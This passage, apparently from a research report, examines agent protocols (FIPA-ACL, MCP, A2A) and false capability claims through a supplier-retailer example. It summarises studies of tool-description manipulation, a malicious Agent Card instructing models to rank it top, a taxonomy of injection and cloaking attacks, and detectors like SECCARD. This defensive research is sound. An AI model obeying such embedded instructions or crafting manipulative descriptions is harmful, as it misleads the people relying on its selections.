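If a supplier wants the order however many boxes it has and loses nothing by delivering late, its claim about stock can convey nothing, like the claims of Akerlof's used-car sellers. Comparisons can be more credible. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two products and earns the same from either, and a buyer wants at most one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and reporting this truthfully raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

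### When talk is enough

Suppose instead that the supplier's lorry can go to either of two loading bays, and the retailer has staff for only one. Both sides gain if they choose the same bay and lose if they don't, and neither cares which bay it is:

| | Staff at bay 1 | Staff at bay 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Lorry to bay 1** | Both gain 1 | Both gain 0 |
| **Lorry to bay 2** | Both gain 0 | Both gain 1 |

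If the supplier and the staff each pick one of two bays at random, they miss each other half the time. One message, "bay 1", solves the problem. It needs no signature or penalty, because once the staff are at bay 1, the supplier wants to send the lorry there.

### What auctions add, and where they stop

Market rules can also change what an agent gains from its message. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design, and they call a rule incentive-compatible if agents do best by reporting their private information truthfully.

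The second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, is a standard example. Suppose three carriers could deliver the retailer's boxes at marginal costs of $150, $180 and $230. If the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid, the first carrier must guess how much it can ask for. If it bids $190 and the second carrier bids $180, the second carrier gets the job despite its higher costs.

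In a second-price auction for a job, the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. Suppose three carriers bid their true costs, and the two lowest are $150 and $180. The carrier with the $150 cost wins and receives $180. Its bid affects whether it wins, but not how much it receives. Bidding above $150 could only make it lose a profitable job, and bidding below $150 could only make it win a job that pays less than its cost. It therefore has no reason to misstate its cost or to guess its rivals' bids.

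This rule works only if the auctioneer is honest. A retailer that runs the auction and sees the bids first can invent a rival bid of $151 and save $29. The rule also gives carriers a reason to be honest about their costs, but not about whether they will deliver. A carrier that plans to take the money and deliver nothing has a cost of zero, so it can bid truthfully and win. As with the postmen, the result holds only if someone can force the winner to make the delivery.

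Without competition, when there is only one buyer and one seller, a similar rule would have the buyer pay the lowest price the seller says it would accept, and the seller receive the highest price the buyer says it would pay. Neither could improve its own price by lying. But in the earlier pairing, the supplier would accept 101.27 yuan and the buyer could resell the item for 199.75. The buyer would therefore pay 101.27 yuan and the supplier would receive 199.75, so someone else would have to provide the other 98.48.

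In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining rules can at once complete every worthwhile deal, leave both sides willing to take part, and do without outside money. Their theorem applies when each side's limit is private and neither can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile.

For example, suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 yuan. The best rules that need no subsidy complete a deal only if the buyer's limit is at least 25 yuan above the seller's. About 44 per cent of worthwhile deals fall through, but these are the least valuable ones, so the traders still obtain 84 per cent of the possible gains. Two agents that understand each other perfectly and follow the best available protocol can therefore still miss a deal that would have helped both.

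### Why a definition cannot make an agent honest

Under FIPA's definition of *inform*, an agent cannot perform the act unless it believes the content. In game theory, this amounts to assuming that the messages an agent can send depend on the facts. Wolitzky notes that models of verifiable information make this assumption and that models of cheap talk do not. The assumption is reasonable when the message is a document that only a supplier with 50 boxes could produce. But any program can send a message labelled *inform*, regardless of how many boxes the supplier has.

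Calling a false message an imitation of *inform* would not help the retailer, because telling an imitation from a real *inform* is as hard as working out whether the supplier is lying. The label would also not change what the supplier gains by sending the message.

The retailer cannot learn more from a more precise format either. If a standard required demand forecasts to two decimal places, a supplier with a bias of 1/20 could still enter any figure, and in equilibrium the retailer could learn at most whether demand was low, medium or high.

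A standard can still help the two sides make full use of those three messages. Every cheap-talk game also has an equilibrium in which the sender's messages are uninformative and the receiver ignores them. Crawford and Sobel's ranges are useful only if both sides expect to use them, and a published standard can create that expectation. The standard can solve this coordination problem because both sides prefer the more informative equilibrium.

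### Two lines of research

Researchers on agent languages and researchers on negotiation often wrote about the same markets, but each group tended to set the other's problem aside. In 1996 Zlotkin and Rosenschein explicitly left open how agents would communicate, whether in a common language or through translation. They assumed that agents could already understand one another and asked how those agents would reach agreements. They used "protocol" to mean the rules for making deals, not the structure of messages. FIPA published a version of the contract net but left strategic bidding out of its message definitions.

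The designers of KQML and FIPA-ACL also wanted messages that would mean the same thing in any application, while Rosenschein and Zlotkin's results depended on the details of each application. For example, if the postmen no longer have to return to the post office, a combined round can be longer than the two separate rounds put together, and the results for subadditive domains no longer apply. A general-purpose language could not include rules that depended on such details.

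These approaches could have been combined. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed that something outside the negotiation would enforce agreements, but did not specify how anyone would establish what the agents had agreed. Singh's public commitments recorded what had been agreed, but gave agents no reason to comply. The $600 penalty for withdrawing from the retailer's contract could be one of Singh's metacommitments, so that an observer could tell when the supplier owed the money. Sandholm and Lesser's analysis could help the two sides set the amount.

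## What MCP and A2A specify and what they leave open, 2024 to 2026

By 2024, language models could interpret requests in ordinary English, so programs from different companies no longer needed a formal language to communicate. They still needed a common way to find one another, send requests and return results. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect models to tools and data, and Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to each other. The two protocols do not define what a sender must believe, which FIPA-ACL did, or what a message commits the sender to do, which Singh had proposed.

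### How a model calls a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) overview distinguishes hosts, clients and servers. A host is an application built around a language model, such as the retailer's buying agent. A client is a connector inside the host. A server offers the host data or functions the model can run, called tools. For example, the supplier could run an MCP server so that buyers can check its stock.

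The retailer's client sends a *tools/list* request, and the server replies with a description of each tool. One entry, slightly abridged, might be:

```
{
  "name": "check_stock",
  "description": "Returns the number of boxes ready to ship",
  "inputSchema":  { "properties": { "item":  { "type": "string"  } } },
  "outputSchema": { "properties": { "boxes": { "type": "integer" } } },
  "annotations":  { "readOnlyHint": true }
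}
```

A tool's input and output schemas define the formats of its inputs and its result. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the language model can choose a tool by itself, using the tool descriptions and the user's request. The client then sends a *tools/call* request with the tool's name and inputs, and the host passes the server's result to the model.

If a tool has an output schema, the server must return an answer that fits it, and the client should check that it does. If the schema requires a number, an answer of "plenty" would fail this check, but an answer of 50 would pass even if the warehouse held 30 boxes.

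The tool's name doesn't show which server is responding, either. Two servers may each offer a tool called *search*, and the specification warns clients not to tell them apart by the servers' own names, because those may also match.

Since July 2026, each MCP request has had to be self-contained. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions and of the opening exchange between client and server. To keep track of an unfinished order, a supplier's server now returns an order number, which the retailer's model must include in later calls.

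### When a server describes itself

The *readOnlyHint* in the example, which indicates that the tool changes nothing, is one of four optional hints about what a tool does. The others cover whether a change could destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside systems. If a server gives no hints, all four default to the most cautious value.

Clients must treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a March 2026 post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the protocol's maintainers explain that a server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. When the maintainers first discussed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by letting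 each client decide how much weight to give the hints. In practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

The maintainers also distinguish hints from contracts. If a label is useful only when it is true, they want something other than the label to enforce it, such as access controls or running the tool in a restricted environment. FIPA had taken the opposite approach and made sincerity part of the definition of the message.

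For a retailer, calling a server "trusted" can mean that the server won't damage the retailer's files or that the data it reports is accurate. A retailer may reasonably trust a well-known supplier's server not to damage its files while doubting the stock figures it reports. The four hints concern only the first kind of trust. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, which protects the retailer from unwanted actions but doesn't show whether the stock figures are accurate.

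### Ordering 50 boxes through A2A

An A2A agent describes itself in an Agent Card, a JSON file that other agents can download from a standard location on its website. They can also find cards through a registry, or their developers can give them the address. The supplier's card might include:

```
{
  "name": "Supplier sales agent",
  "description": "Answers stock questions and takes wholesale orders",
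  "skills": [{
    "id": "weekly-orders",
    "name": "Weekly wholesale orders",
    "description": "Delivers up to 50 boxes within the week",
    "tags": ["wholesale", "delivery"]
  }]
}
```

A full card also gives the agent's address, the formats it accepts and how clients must log in. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires agents to declare their addresses and connection methods accurately, but it has no such rule for skills, which it describes as behaviours that the agent "is likely to succeed at". A card may carry a signature, but the signature does not verify the skills.

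The retailer's agent reads the card, decides that the skill fits and sends a message:

```
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m-1",
    "parts": [{ "text": "Please deliver 50 boxes by Friday." }]
  }
}
```

The message format has no field for the skill the retailer wants, so the supplier's agent must infer it from the text. The agent can reply with a message or open a task, which is a record of a piece of work with an identifier and a current state. While the work is under way, the state is *submitted* or *working*. It changes to *input-required* if the agent needs more information, and to *auth-required* if the agent needs authorisation. A task ends as *completed*, *failed*, *canceled* or *rejected*.

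The *input-required* state could have prevented the confusion over Friday. The supplier's agent could have paused the task to ask what the deadline meant, and the retailer's agent would have replied within the same task.

The retailer's agent can check the task's state from time to time, keep a connection open for updates or give the supplier an address for notifications. The task's output arrives as an artifact, which can contain text, files or structured data. On Monday afternoon, the supplier's agent might return:

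```
{
  "task": {
    "id": "t-1",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
    "artifacts": [{
      "artifactId": "a-1",
      "name": "Order confirmation",
      "parts": [{ "text": "50 boxes in stock. Delivery by Friday." }]
    }]
  }
}
```

### What the retailer's agent cannot see

A2A is designed to let agents work together without revealing their plans, memory or tools, a principle its designers call opaque execution. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, summarises what the caller gets as a card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through. Companies have good reasons to want this opacity. For example, a supplier would be reluctant to join a market in which buyers could read its agent's instructions and find its lowest price.

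Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that opacity also makes it harder to find faults, verify work and decide who is liable. They expect companies to need more detailed records than A2A guarantees.

Singh proposed a public record of commitments to deal with agents that nobody can inspect, but A2A does not include one. An A2A task has fields for its state, outputs and history, but none for a price, a deadline or who owes what to whom.

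Even the history is not an independent record, because the supplier's agent decides which messages to keep in it. The specification also warns clients not to rely on messages for critical information. A cautious retailer would keep its own log and ask for the agreed terms in an artifact. But A2A provides signatures only for Agent Cards, not messages or tasks, so the retailer might struggle to prove to an outsider that the supplier's agent had sent those terms.

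### Compared with FIPA-ACL

| | FIPA-ACL | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of act | 22 defined message types | Technical operations, such as listing or calling a tool | A general-purpose message, plus task states |
| Required belief | The sender of *inform* must believe the content | None | None |
| Shared vocabulary | A field that names an ontology | A schema for each tool's inputs and, optionally, its outputs | Text, files or data, with optional extensions for particular fields |
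| Agreement | The sender reports an intention | No separate concept | The agent opens a task |
| Changing one's mind | Departs from FIPA's account of intention | No separate concept | The agent can mark an unfinished task *rejected* |

The last row matters when the supplier gets its better offer on Thursday. If the supplier's agent has kept the task open as *working*, it can change the state to *rejected*. The specification allows this even after work has begun, if an agent decides it "can't or won't proceed". The retailer at least learns that the boxes aren't coming, which FIPA's *agree* did not guarantee, but the supplier has followed the protocol and owes the retailer nothing under its rules.

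A2A's task states serve some of the functions of performatives. *Rejected* resembles a refusal, and *input-required* usually accompanies a question. But the text of a message isn't labelled as an enquiry, an order or a promise, so the receiving model has to infer which it is. Opening a task doesn't distinguish an enquiry from an order, because agents open tasks when work needs tracking, and a long enquiry may need tracking too.

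Vocabulary raises a similar problem. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that asks for a flight to "New York" without specifying the airport. It also notes that FIPA's ontology field was only a label and did nothing to help agents whose vocabularies differed. The paper's sample A2A message includes a field for the performative, but the A2A 1.0 specification has no such field.

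They propose that agents first agree on a schema, which the receiver then uses to find what is missing or ambiguous in a request and ask about it. In one test, the language model Claude Sonnet interpreted flight requests that didn't specify an airline. It got none right by guessing, 67 per cent by asking free-form questions, and 72 per cent with the schema. The schema method used one model call per request, while free-form questions took about three. On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, the scores were 35 per cent for guessing, 44 per cent for free-form questions and 52 per cent for the schema.

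Fleming and colleagues then removed the list of possible meanings from the schema. This erased most of the gain on the general-knowledge questions but none of it on the flights, where the model only had to detect that something was missing. In all the tests, a program that had the right answer replied truthfully to every question. The results therefore support using shared schemas to remedy miscoordination, but the tests did not cover a supplier that wants the buyer to misunderstand.

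Giving up formal definitions made MCP and A2A much easier to adopt. Both use JSON messages over ordinary web connections, so developers can use familiar software and existing login systems. A programmer doesn't have to decide what an agent "believes", and a supplier can describe a new service in a sentence without first agreeing on an ontology with its buyers.

The drawback is that software can no longer work out what a message implies from a published definition. It has to rely on a model's reading of the text, and two models may read the same sentence differently. But the retailer has lost little protection against a dishonest supplier, because FIPA's rules only assumed sincerity. The retailer is arguably better off with A2A's *failed* state, which means only that the task ended with an error and, unlike FIPA's *failure*, implies nothing about the sender's good faith.

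### What "completed" establishes

The A2A specification defines *completed* as meaning that a task "has finished successfully", but the two sides may disagree about what the task was. The retailer's message asked for a delivery, so its agent may take *completed* on Monday to mean that the boxes have arrived. The supplier's agent may have meant only that it had booked the order. Both could be honest, and they could avoid the problem by agreeing on a data field that separates "order accepted" from "goods delivered".

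A dishonest supplier could still mark the delivery complete without sending anything, because its own agent sets the state and the specification requires no evidence. Artifacts are optional, and one of the specification's sample responses shows a completed task with none.

The retailer can rely on the "completed" label to mean only that the task accepts no further messages. An agent that tries to send one should get an error. To complain about missing boxes, the retailer's agent has to open a new task, which can refer to the old one but which the supplier's agent may reject.

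The label matters less when the receiver can check the output. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent turns a written description into a formal software model. A second agent checks the model with a parser, and a third uses a language model to compare it with the original description. If either check finds a fault, the first agent tries again. The coordinating agent therefore doesn't have to rely on the first agent's claim that it finished the job properly. An order confirmation can pass similar checks for format and wording, but someone still has to check for the goods themselves.

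### Whether A2A adds anything to MCP

A supplier could put its sales agent behind an MCP tool called *place_order*, and buyers that already used MCP would not need a second protocol. Predoaia and colleagues report that practitioners often make this argument. To test it, they built their system once with MCP and once with A2A. The MCP version was simpler, but they had to write their own code to track conversations and progress. A2A provided these features but made the system substantially more complex. The researchers warn against generalising from a single pattern of cooperation. Their agents also all worked towards the same result, so the study did not cover dealings between rival companies.

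According to the A2A specification, the protocols do different jobs. An agent uses MCP to call a particular function with inputs in a set format, and A2A to hand a piece of work to another agent, which decides how to do it, asks questions and reports progress. The supplier's agent might take the retailer's order through A2A and then use MCP to query its own warehouse.

That answer is less persuasive since MCP's July 2026 release. An MCP tool can now reply that it needs more input, much as an A2A agent can, and an extension called Tasks covers long-running work. The extension works only if both sides support it, whereas every A2A agent uses the same task states and publishes a card. This makes A2A more convenient for strangers who want to work together, but the supplier's stock figure is no more reliable from an A2A agent than from an MCP tool.

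### Governance and use

Competing companies are now developing both protocols within the same organisation:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic publishes MCP |
| April 2025 | Google launches A2A, which it later donates to the Linux Foundation |
| August 2025 | IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merges into A2A |
| December 2025 | The Linux Foundation forms the Agentic AI Foundation, with MCP as a founding project |
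| March 2026 | A2A 1.0, the first stable version, appears |
| July 2026 | MCP drops sessions |
| August 2026 | A2A joins MCP under the Agentic AI Foundation |

The Agentic AI Foundation's announcement (2025) names Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the founding contributors. Some developers thought setting up a foundation was premature, including one quoted by InfoQ (2025) who considered MCP, then barely a year old, too unsettled to have its own.

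Both protocols have changed quickly. A comparison of A2A versions from the Agentic AI Foundation shows that the standard name of the card file changed in July 2025, and that version 1.0 renamed the main operations. An agent from early 2025 could therefore look for a card in the wrong place. KQML's dialects had caused similar trouble. A2A now partly addresses the problem by having clients state which version they are using and requiring an agent that doesn't support that version to return an error that identifies the problem.

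The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes A2A as backed by over 150 organisations, including direct competitors. It does not explain what backing involves or say how many agents, tasks or users there are. Google, Microsoft and Amazon support A2A on their cloud platforms, so customers can build A2A agents there, but this does not show how many have done so.

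The foundation's named deployments are better evidence. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect to such assistants, letting users send messages and start calls through them. The agents belong to different companies, but both companies want the user's call to go through. The foundation also reports production use in supply chains and finance, where interests are more likely to conflict, but gives few details. Google and PayPal are adding a payment protocol for shopping agents.

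The figures for MCP are more concrete. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems may fetch the same package many times. In the same post, an executive at Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reported strong uptake of MCP and said that agents now make nearly 20 per cent of the interactive queries on its service. That figure covers only one company, but it measures use rather than downloads. The foundation's announcement gives no comparable number for A2A, although outsiders can collect and examine the Agent Cards that agents make public.

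## False and inflated claims about what an agent can do, 2025 to 2026

Before ordering, the retailer's agent reads Agent Cards or tool descriptions and picks a supplier that seems to fit the task. Each supplier writes its own description and gains when a buyer chooses it, so its interests can diverge from the retailer's before their agents exchange a message. The retailer wants the supplier most likely to deliver 50 boxes by Friday, but even a supplier with only 30 boxes wants the order.

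Overclaiming means advertising a capability or reliability that the agent does not have. It can be an error or a lie. For example, a supplier's agent may advertise "Delivers up to 50 boxes within the week" because a developer forgot to change the text after a depot closed, or because a sales manager who knew the limit was 30 wrote 50 to beat a rival. The supplier will probably correct an error once someone points it out, but if it lied, it needs a reason to stop.

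### A market for lemons

Mittal (2026) argues in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that agents advertising their own skills create the kind of market that Akerlof described for used cars. Buyers in that market cannot judge a car's condition, so they offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of the best cars find that price too low and keep their cars. This lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, so buyers offer less and more owners of good cars withdraw. In the extreme case, only the bad cars, or "lemons", remain.

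In Mittal's version, each agent has a true reliability, which is the probability that it does a given kind of task correctly, and an advertised capability. The buyer sees only the advertised capability, which in both MCP and A2A is just whether the agent lists a skill. Neither protocol has a standard field for how often the agent succeeds, what evidence supports the claim or when the claim expires. A supplier that fills 92 per cent of its orders correctly and one that fills 55 per cent can therefore publish the same card.

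Suppose half the suppliers are of each kind, and a correct delivery is worth $100 to the retailer while a failed one is worth nothing. If the retailer knew which supplier was which, it would pay up to $92 in advance to a reliable one and $55 to an unreliable one. Since it cannot tell, it offers every supplier the average:

```
Average reliability:   0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.735
Price offered:         0.735 × $100 = $73.50
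```

A reliable supplier with costs of $80 an order would leave the market. The retailer would then face only unreliable suppliers and pay $55. A reliable supplier with costs of $70 could stay, but if it spends $10 of that on careful checking, it could stop checking and still receive $73.50. Mittal proves that under these conditions no supplier invests in reliability, however little reliability costs.

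A good supplier cannot set itself apart by describing itself more impressively. Any supplier can use words such as "rigorously tested" without proof, so unreliable suppliers would soon add them too.

Mittal illustrates the argument with a simulated market in which half the providers start out reliable. Within a few rounds, almost none still invest in reliability, and the success rate falls to 55 per cent. Mittal chose the input values and queried no language models, so the simulation shows how the market model behaves but doesn't measure how common overclaiming is. The paper contains no new measurements of real agents.

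### Three agents at 85 per cent

Missing information about reliability does more damage when agents delegate to one another. In Mittal's example, a planning agent reviewing a contract asks one agent to extract the obligations. That agent asks a second to summarise clauses, which asks a third to resolve cross-references. If each is right 85 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only about 61 per cent of the time:

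```
0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.614
```

Even if each of these agents honestly lists a skill it has, the planner has no success rates to multiply.

The figure of 61 per cent holds only if the agents' errors are independent, and Mittal acknowledges that agents with similar training data tend to fail on the same inputs. The chain would be right 85 per cent of the time if all three agents failed on exactly the same contracts, but only 55 per cent of the time if no two failed on the same contract, because their separate 15 per cent failure rates would then add up.

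### How well the lemons model fits

Mittal's proof assumes that providers know how reliable they are. Yet the failure Mittal considers most typical of these networks is an honest one, in which an agent gives a fluent wrong answer because it overrates its ability. This leaves the buyer no better off than a lie would. Mittal's proposed "Trust Layer" of tests and reputation records aims to make overclaiming unprofitable, which may deter a dishonest provider, but a provider that sincerely overrates itself must first discover its mistake.

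The proof also assumes that buyers learn about providers only from what providers write. This is reasonable for a first order from a stranger, but a retailer that has ordered from the same supplier ten times has its own delivery records, and the supplier risks losing future orders. Even among strangers, reliable suppliers will stay in the market if the average price covers their costs and their reliability requires no extra spending.

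Mittal's buyers know that anyone can write "rigorously tested", so they ignore the phrase. Experiments suggest that language models are more easily swayed by such claims.

### How wording changes a model's choice

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and two tools that could fulfil it. The tools were identical except that the researchers had edited one description. They used 258 requests and presented each pair in both orders, because a tool's position alone had a large effect on which one a model chose. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80 per cent of cases and the second in 14 per cent.

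The table shows how many times as often each model correctly used the edited tool as the original:

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool the most effective for the purpose | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Adds that models should call it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Says it is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Says Google developed it | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Says over 100,000 users trust it | 1.3 | 1.0 |
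| Combines several edits | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The second edit includes both a claim and an instruction, but claiming to be the most effective tool worked well by itself. Faghih and colleagues then tested ten models, and all of them favoured the edited tool when the claim and instruction were combined. The reasoning model o4-mini correctly used the edited tool in 87 per cent of cases and the original in none.

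The two tools in this experiment worked equally well, so choosing the one with the unsupported boast did no harm. The results therefore show how many orders a supplier might gain through wording, but not how much a buyer would lose. They also suggest that honest suppliers could fare worse than in Mittal's market, where an overclaiming supplier is treated like everyone else. Here, the tool with the boast got most of the work.

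An attacker can also automate the search for effective wording. *ToolTweak* (2025) reports tests of optimised tool names and descriptions in which random choice would have selected the target tool 20 per cent of the time. Agents based on DeepSeek chose it about 60 per cent of the time on average, even when a different model had produced the wording. Agents based on Gemini and Llama mostly chose it 20 to 40 per cent of the time.

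A provider can also gain from better wording without deceiving anyone. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared MCP servers that did the same job. A server whose description met the paper's standards for accuracy, clarity about its purpose, completeness and brevity won 72 per cent of selections, where an even split would have given it 20 per cent. Preferring a clearly described tool may be sensible, since a model is more likely to use it correctly. A jump in a provider's orders after it rewrites its description is therefore weak evidence of overclaiming.

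Ordinary differences in wording also affect which service a model selects. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable online services, with 100 requests for each group. Every request was run five times so that each service appeared first once. On a measure that averages bias towards particular services and bias towards particular positions, 25 to 38 per cent of the models' selections would have had to change for the services and positions to be chosen evenly. The best predictor of selection was how closely a service's description matched the request, while promotional wording had little consistent effect.

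That last result appears to conflict with the success of boasts in the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, but the studies' designs may explain the difference. Blankenstein and colleagues compared existing descriptions that differed in many ways, whereas Faghih and colleagues added one blunt sentence to an otherwise identical description. Mild marketing language may be harder to detect among many other differences than an explicit claim to be the best tool for the job.

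A provider may influence a model before the model reads any card. Blankenstein and colleagues continued training a small model on text filled with one service's description, and the model's use of that service rose from 0.6 to 12.8 per cent.

To make selection fairer, they had one model list the services that could do the job and then picked from the list at random. The list almost never included an unsuitable service, though it left out about 11 per cent of the suitable ones. Random selection removes the reward for exaggerating, but a supplier that falsely claims a skill can still get onto the list. It also gives a reliable supplier no more orders than an unreliable one with the same listed skills, which is the problem Mittal describes.

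The wording of a tool's description can also affect whether a model uses the tool at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the small model Phi-4 called the same tool in 45, 92 or 77 per cent of trials on one set of tasks, depending on which of three descriptions it was given. None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026, which may be less easily influenced.

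### What public Agent Cards contain

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, looked for inflated and manipulative claims in Agent Cards that anyone can download. They probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. The probe would miss cards that companies share in other ways, so the number of A2A agents in use may be much higher.

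Two people independently read every card and labelled it benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 of the 310 and settled the rest by discussion, ending with 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein. It included claims such as "94.7% accuracy" and an instruction to any model recommending such agents that Einstein "should be the top recommendation".

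The labels describe the text of the cards, because the reviewers did not test the agents. A "benign" card may list a skill that its agent lacks, and whoever wrote a "suspicious" one may have exaggerated out of enthusiasm rather than dishonesty. The survey therefore shows that openly manipulative cards were rare in this small public sample, but not how many cards were accurate.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also sorted possible manipulations into ten types:

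| Aim | Type | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Influence selection | Indirect injection | Gives the reading model direct orders |
| | Ranking manipulation | Uses exaggerated or unsupported claims to win preference |
| | Evaluator manipulation | Tries to influence a model that is checking the card |
| Misrepresent abilities | Skill deception | Lists false, misleading or exaggerated skills |
| | Skill chaining | Lists skills that are harmless alone but risky together |
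| | Out-of-context skills | Lists skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose |
| Avoid detection | Unicode tricks | Disguises text with look-alike characters or unusual encodings |
| | Context pollution | Buries the harmful part in irrelevant text |
| | URL pivot | Sends the buyer's agent to a deceptive address |
| | Metadata gaps | Leaves out or garbles information to hinder checks |

Ranking manipulation and skill deception are the attack types closest to overclaiming. Both imply intent, but a developer could exaggerate an agent's skill in the same way by mistake.

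### Detecting manipulation from the text

The researchers built a checker called SECCARD. It first confirms that a card has the required fields, then applies fixed rules to check for warning signs such as superlatives, invisible characters and skills unrelated to the agent's purpose. Separately, a language model judge labels the card benign, suspicious or malicious. Most of the evaluation concerns this judge, for which the researchers tried nine models.

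For one test they took 60 benign cards from the survey and made ten altered versions of each, one for every type of manipulation. Together with the originals, this gave 660 cards. A second set contained 260 manipulative cards that a language model had written from scratch, ranging from crude to subtle. The table gives results for four of the nine judges:

| Judge | Altered real cards caught | Unaltered originals wrongly flagged | Invented cards caught | Benign survey cards wrongly flagged |
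|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 0.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% | 14.9% |

The best judge, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0 per cent of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. The nine judges caught between 25.8 and 92.3 per cent of the invented cards, although all received the same instructions. None of the invented cards was benign, so a judge that called every card malicious would have scored 100 per cent on them.

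False alarms matter more when most cards are benign. Among the 310 survey cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that people had labelled suspicious or malicious, but it also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged nearly half the benign cards, so a buyer that followed its warnings would turn away many harmless suppliers.

GPT-5.5 also caught 98 per cent of the altered real cards with deceptive skills. That is possible only when the deception shows in the text, for example because a claim is implausible or contradicts the rest of the card. Suppose two suppliers both publish "Delivers up to 50 boxes within the week", but one can deliver 50 and the other only 30. A checker that reads only the cards cannot tell them apart, so it must either pass the false claim or reject the true one.

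Honest mistakes are at least as hard to catch, because a developer who believes a claim has no reason to word it suspiciously. Accurate claims can also look suspicious. The researchers give "94.7% accuracy" as an example of language used in ranking manipulation, but a supplier that had measured its accuracy carefully might publish the same figure, so the buyer would need to see the evidence for it.

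### Comparing descriptions with code

When a tool's code is available, an inspector can check it against the tool's description. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. Their automated checker prompts a language model to judge whether the description and code agree, then separately prompts it to look for inconsistencies. If the answers conflict, a further step evaluates the reasons for each.

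The checker found a mismatch in 9.93 per cent of the tools, and 35 per cent of the servers had at least one such tool. Overclaimed functionality was the most common type, accounting for 35.4 per cent of the mismatches, or about 3.5 per cent of all the tools. One tool for placing orders on an exchange was described as asking the user for approval, but its code submitted orders immediately. Another was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service.

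Shi and colleagues did not determine how many of these mismatches were deliberate. They suggest that many overclaiming descriptions list features that developers intended to add. Some other mismatches look like mistakes, such as a tool that promised weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates, since a provider would gain little from giving the wrong kind of answer. The missing approval step might be an unfinished feature or a way to get users to trust an unsafe tool, and the code would be the same in either case.

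Other evidence points to widespread carelessness. Wang and colleagues found that 3,449 of 10,831 MCP servers explained their tools' inputs incorrectly and 3,093 failed to describe what their tools returned. These flaws mostly hurt the provider, because models are less likely to choose a badly described tool. Developers therefore have an incentive to cooperate, so better documentation habits and automatic checks before publication should reduce such errors.

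Inspecting code helps the retailer much less, for the same reasons that limited Wooldridge's method of verifying agents. The supplier can keep its code private, and even an accurately described *check_stock* tool could read a false figure from the database.

### Abilities left off the card

A card can also mislead by leaving something out. In *capability cloaking*, a provider lists only harmless skills and omits the agent's hidden functions. For example, a supplier's agent might take orders as advertised but also pass the retailer's sales forecasts to a competitor. Overclaiming is the reverse, where the card lists something the agent cannot do.

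In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this attack and five others on a system built from A2A's official sample code. A host agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash passed users' requests to three remote agents. The researchers gave one remote agent hidden functions behind a benign-looking card, then ran ordinary tasks. The system never detected the cloaked agent. The system's average score on the tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

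The official samples are demonstrations, so a company's own system might include monitoring that they lack. The 100 per cent success rate still shows that following A2A does not by itself expose a mismatch between an agent's card and its behaviour. The researchers created this mismatch on purpose, but such mismatches can also be accidental. About a quarter of the mismatches that Shi and colleagues found in MCP tools were undeclared side effects, such as leaving extra files on the user's system, and some of these may have been oversights.

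Li and colleagues also tested whether models could pick out a genuine Agent Card from among ten altered copies. The models failed about 82 per cent of the time, only slightly better than random guessing, which would fail 91 per cent of the time. A verified signature could help identify the altered copies, but not a cloaked agent, because its card does come from the provider it names.

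## Messages that the receiving model treats as orders, 2025 to 2026

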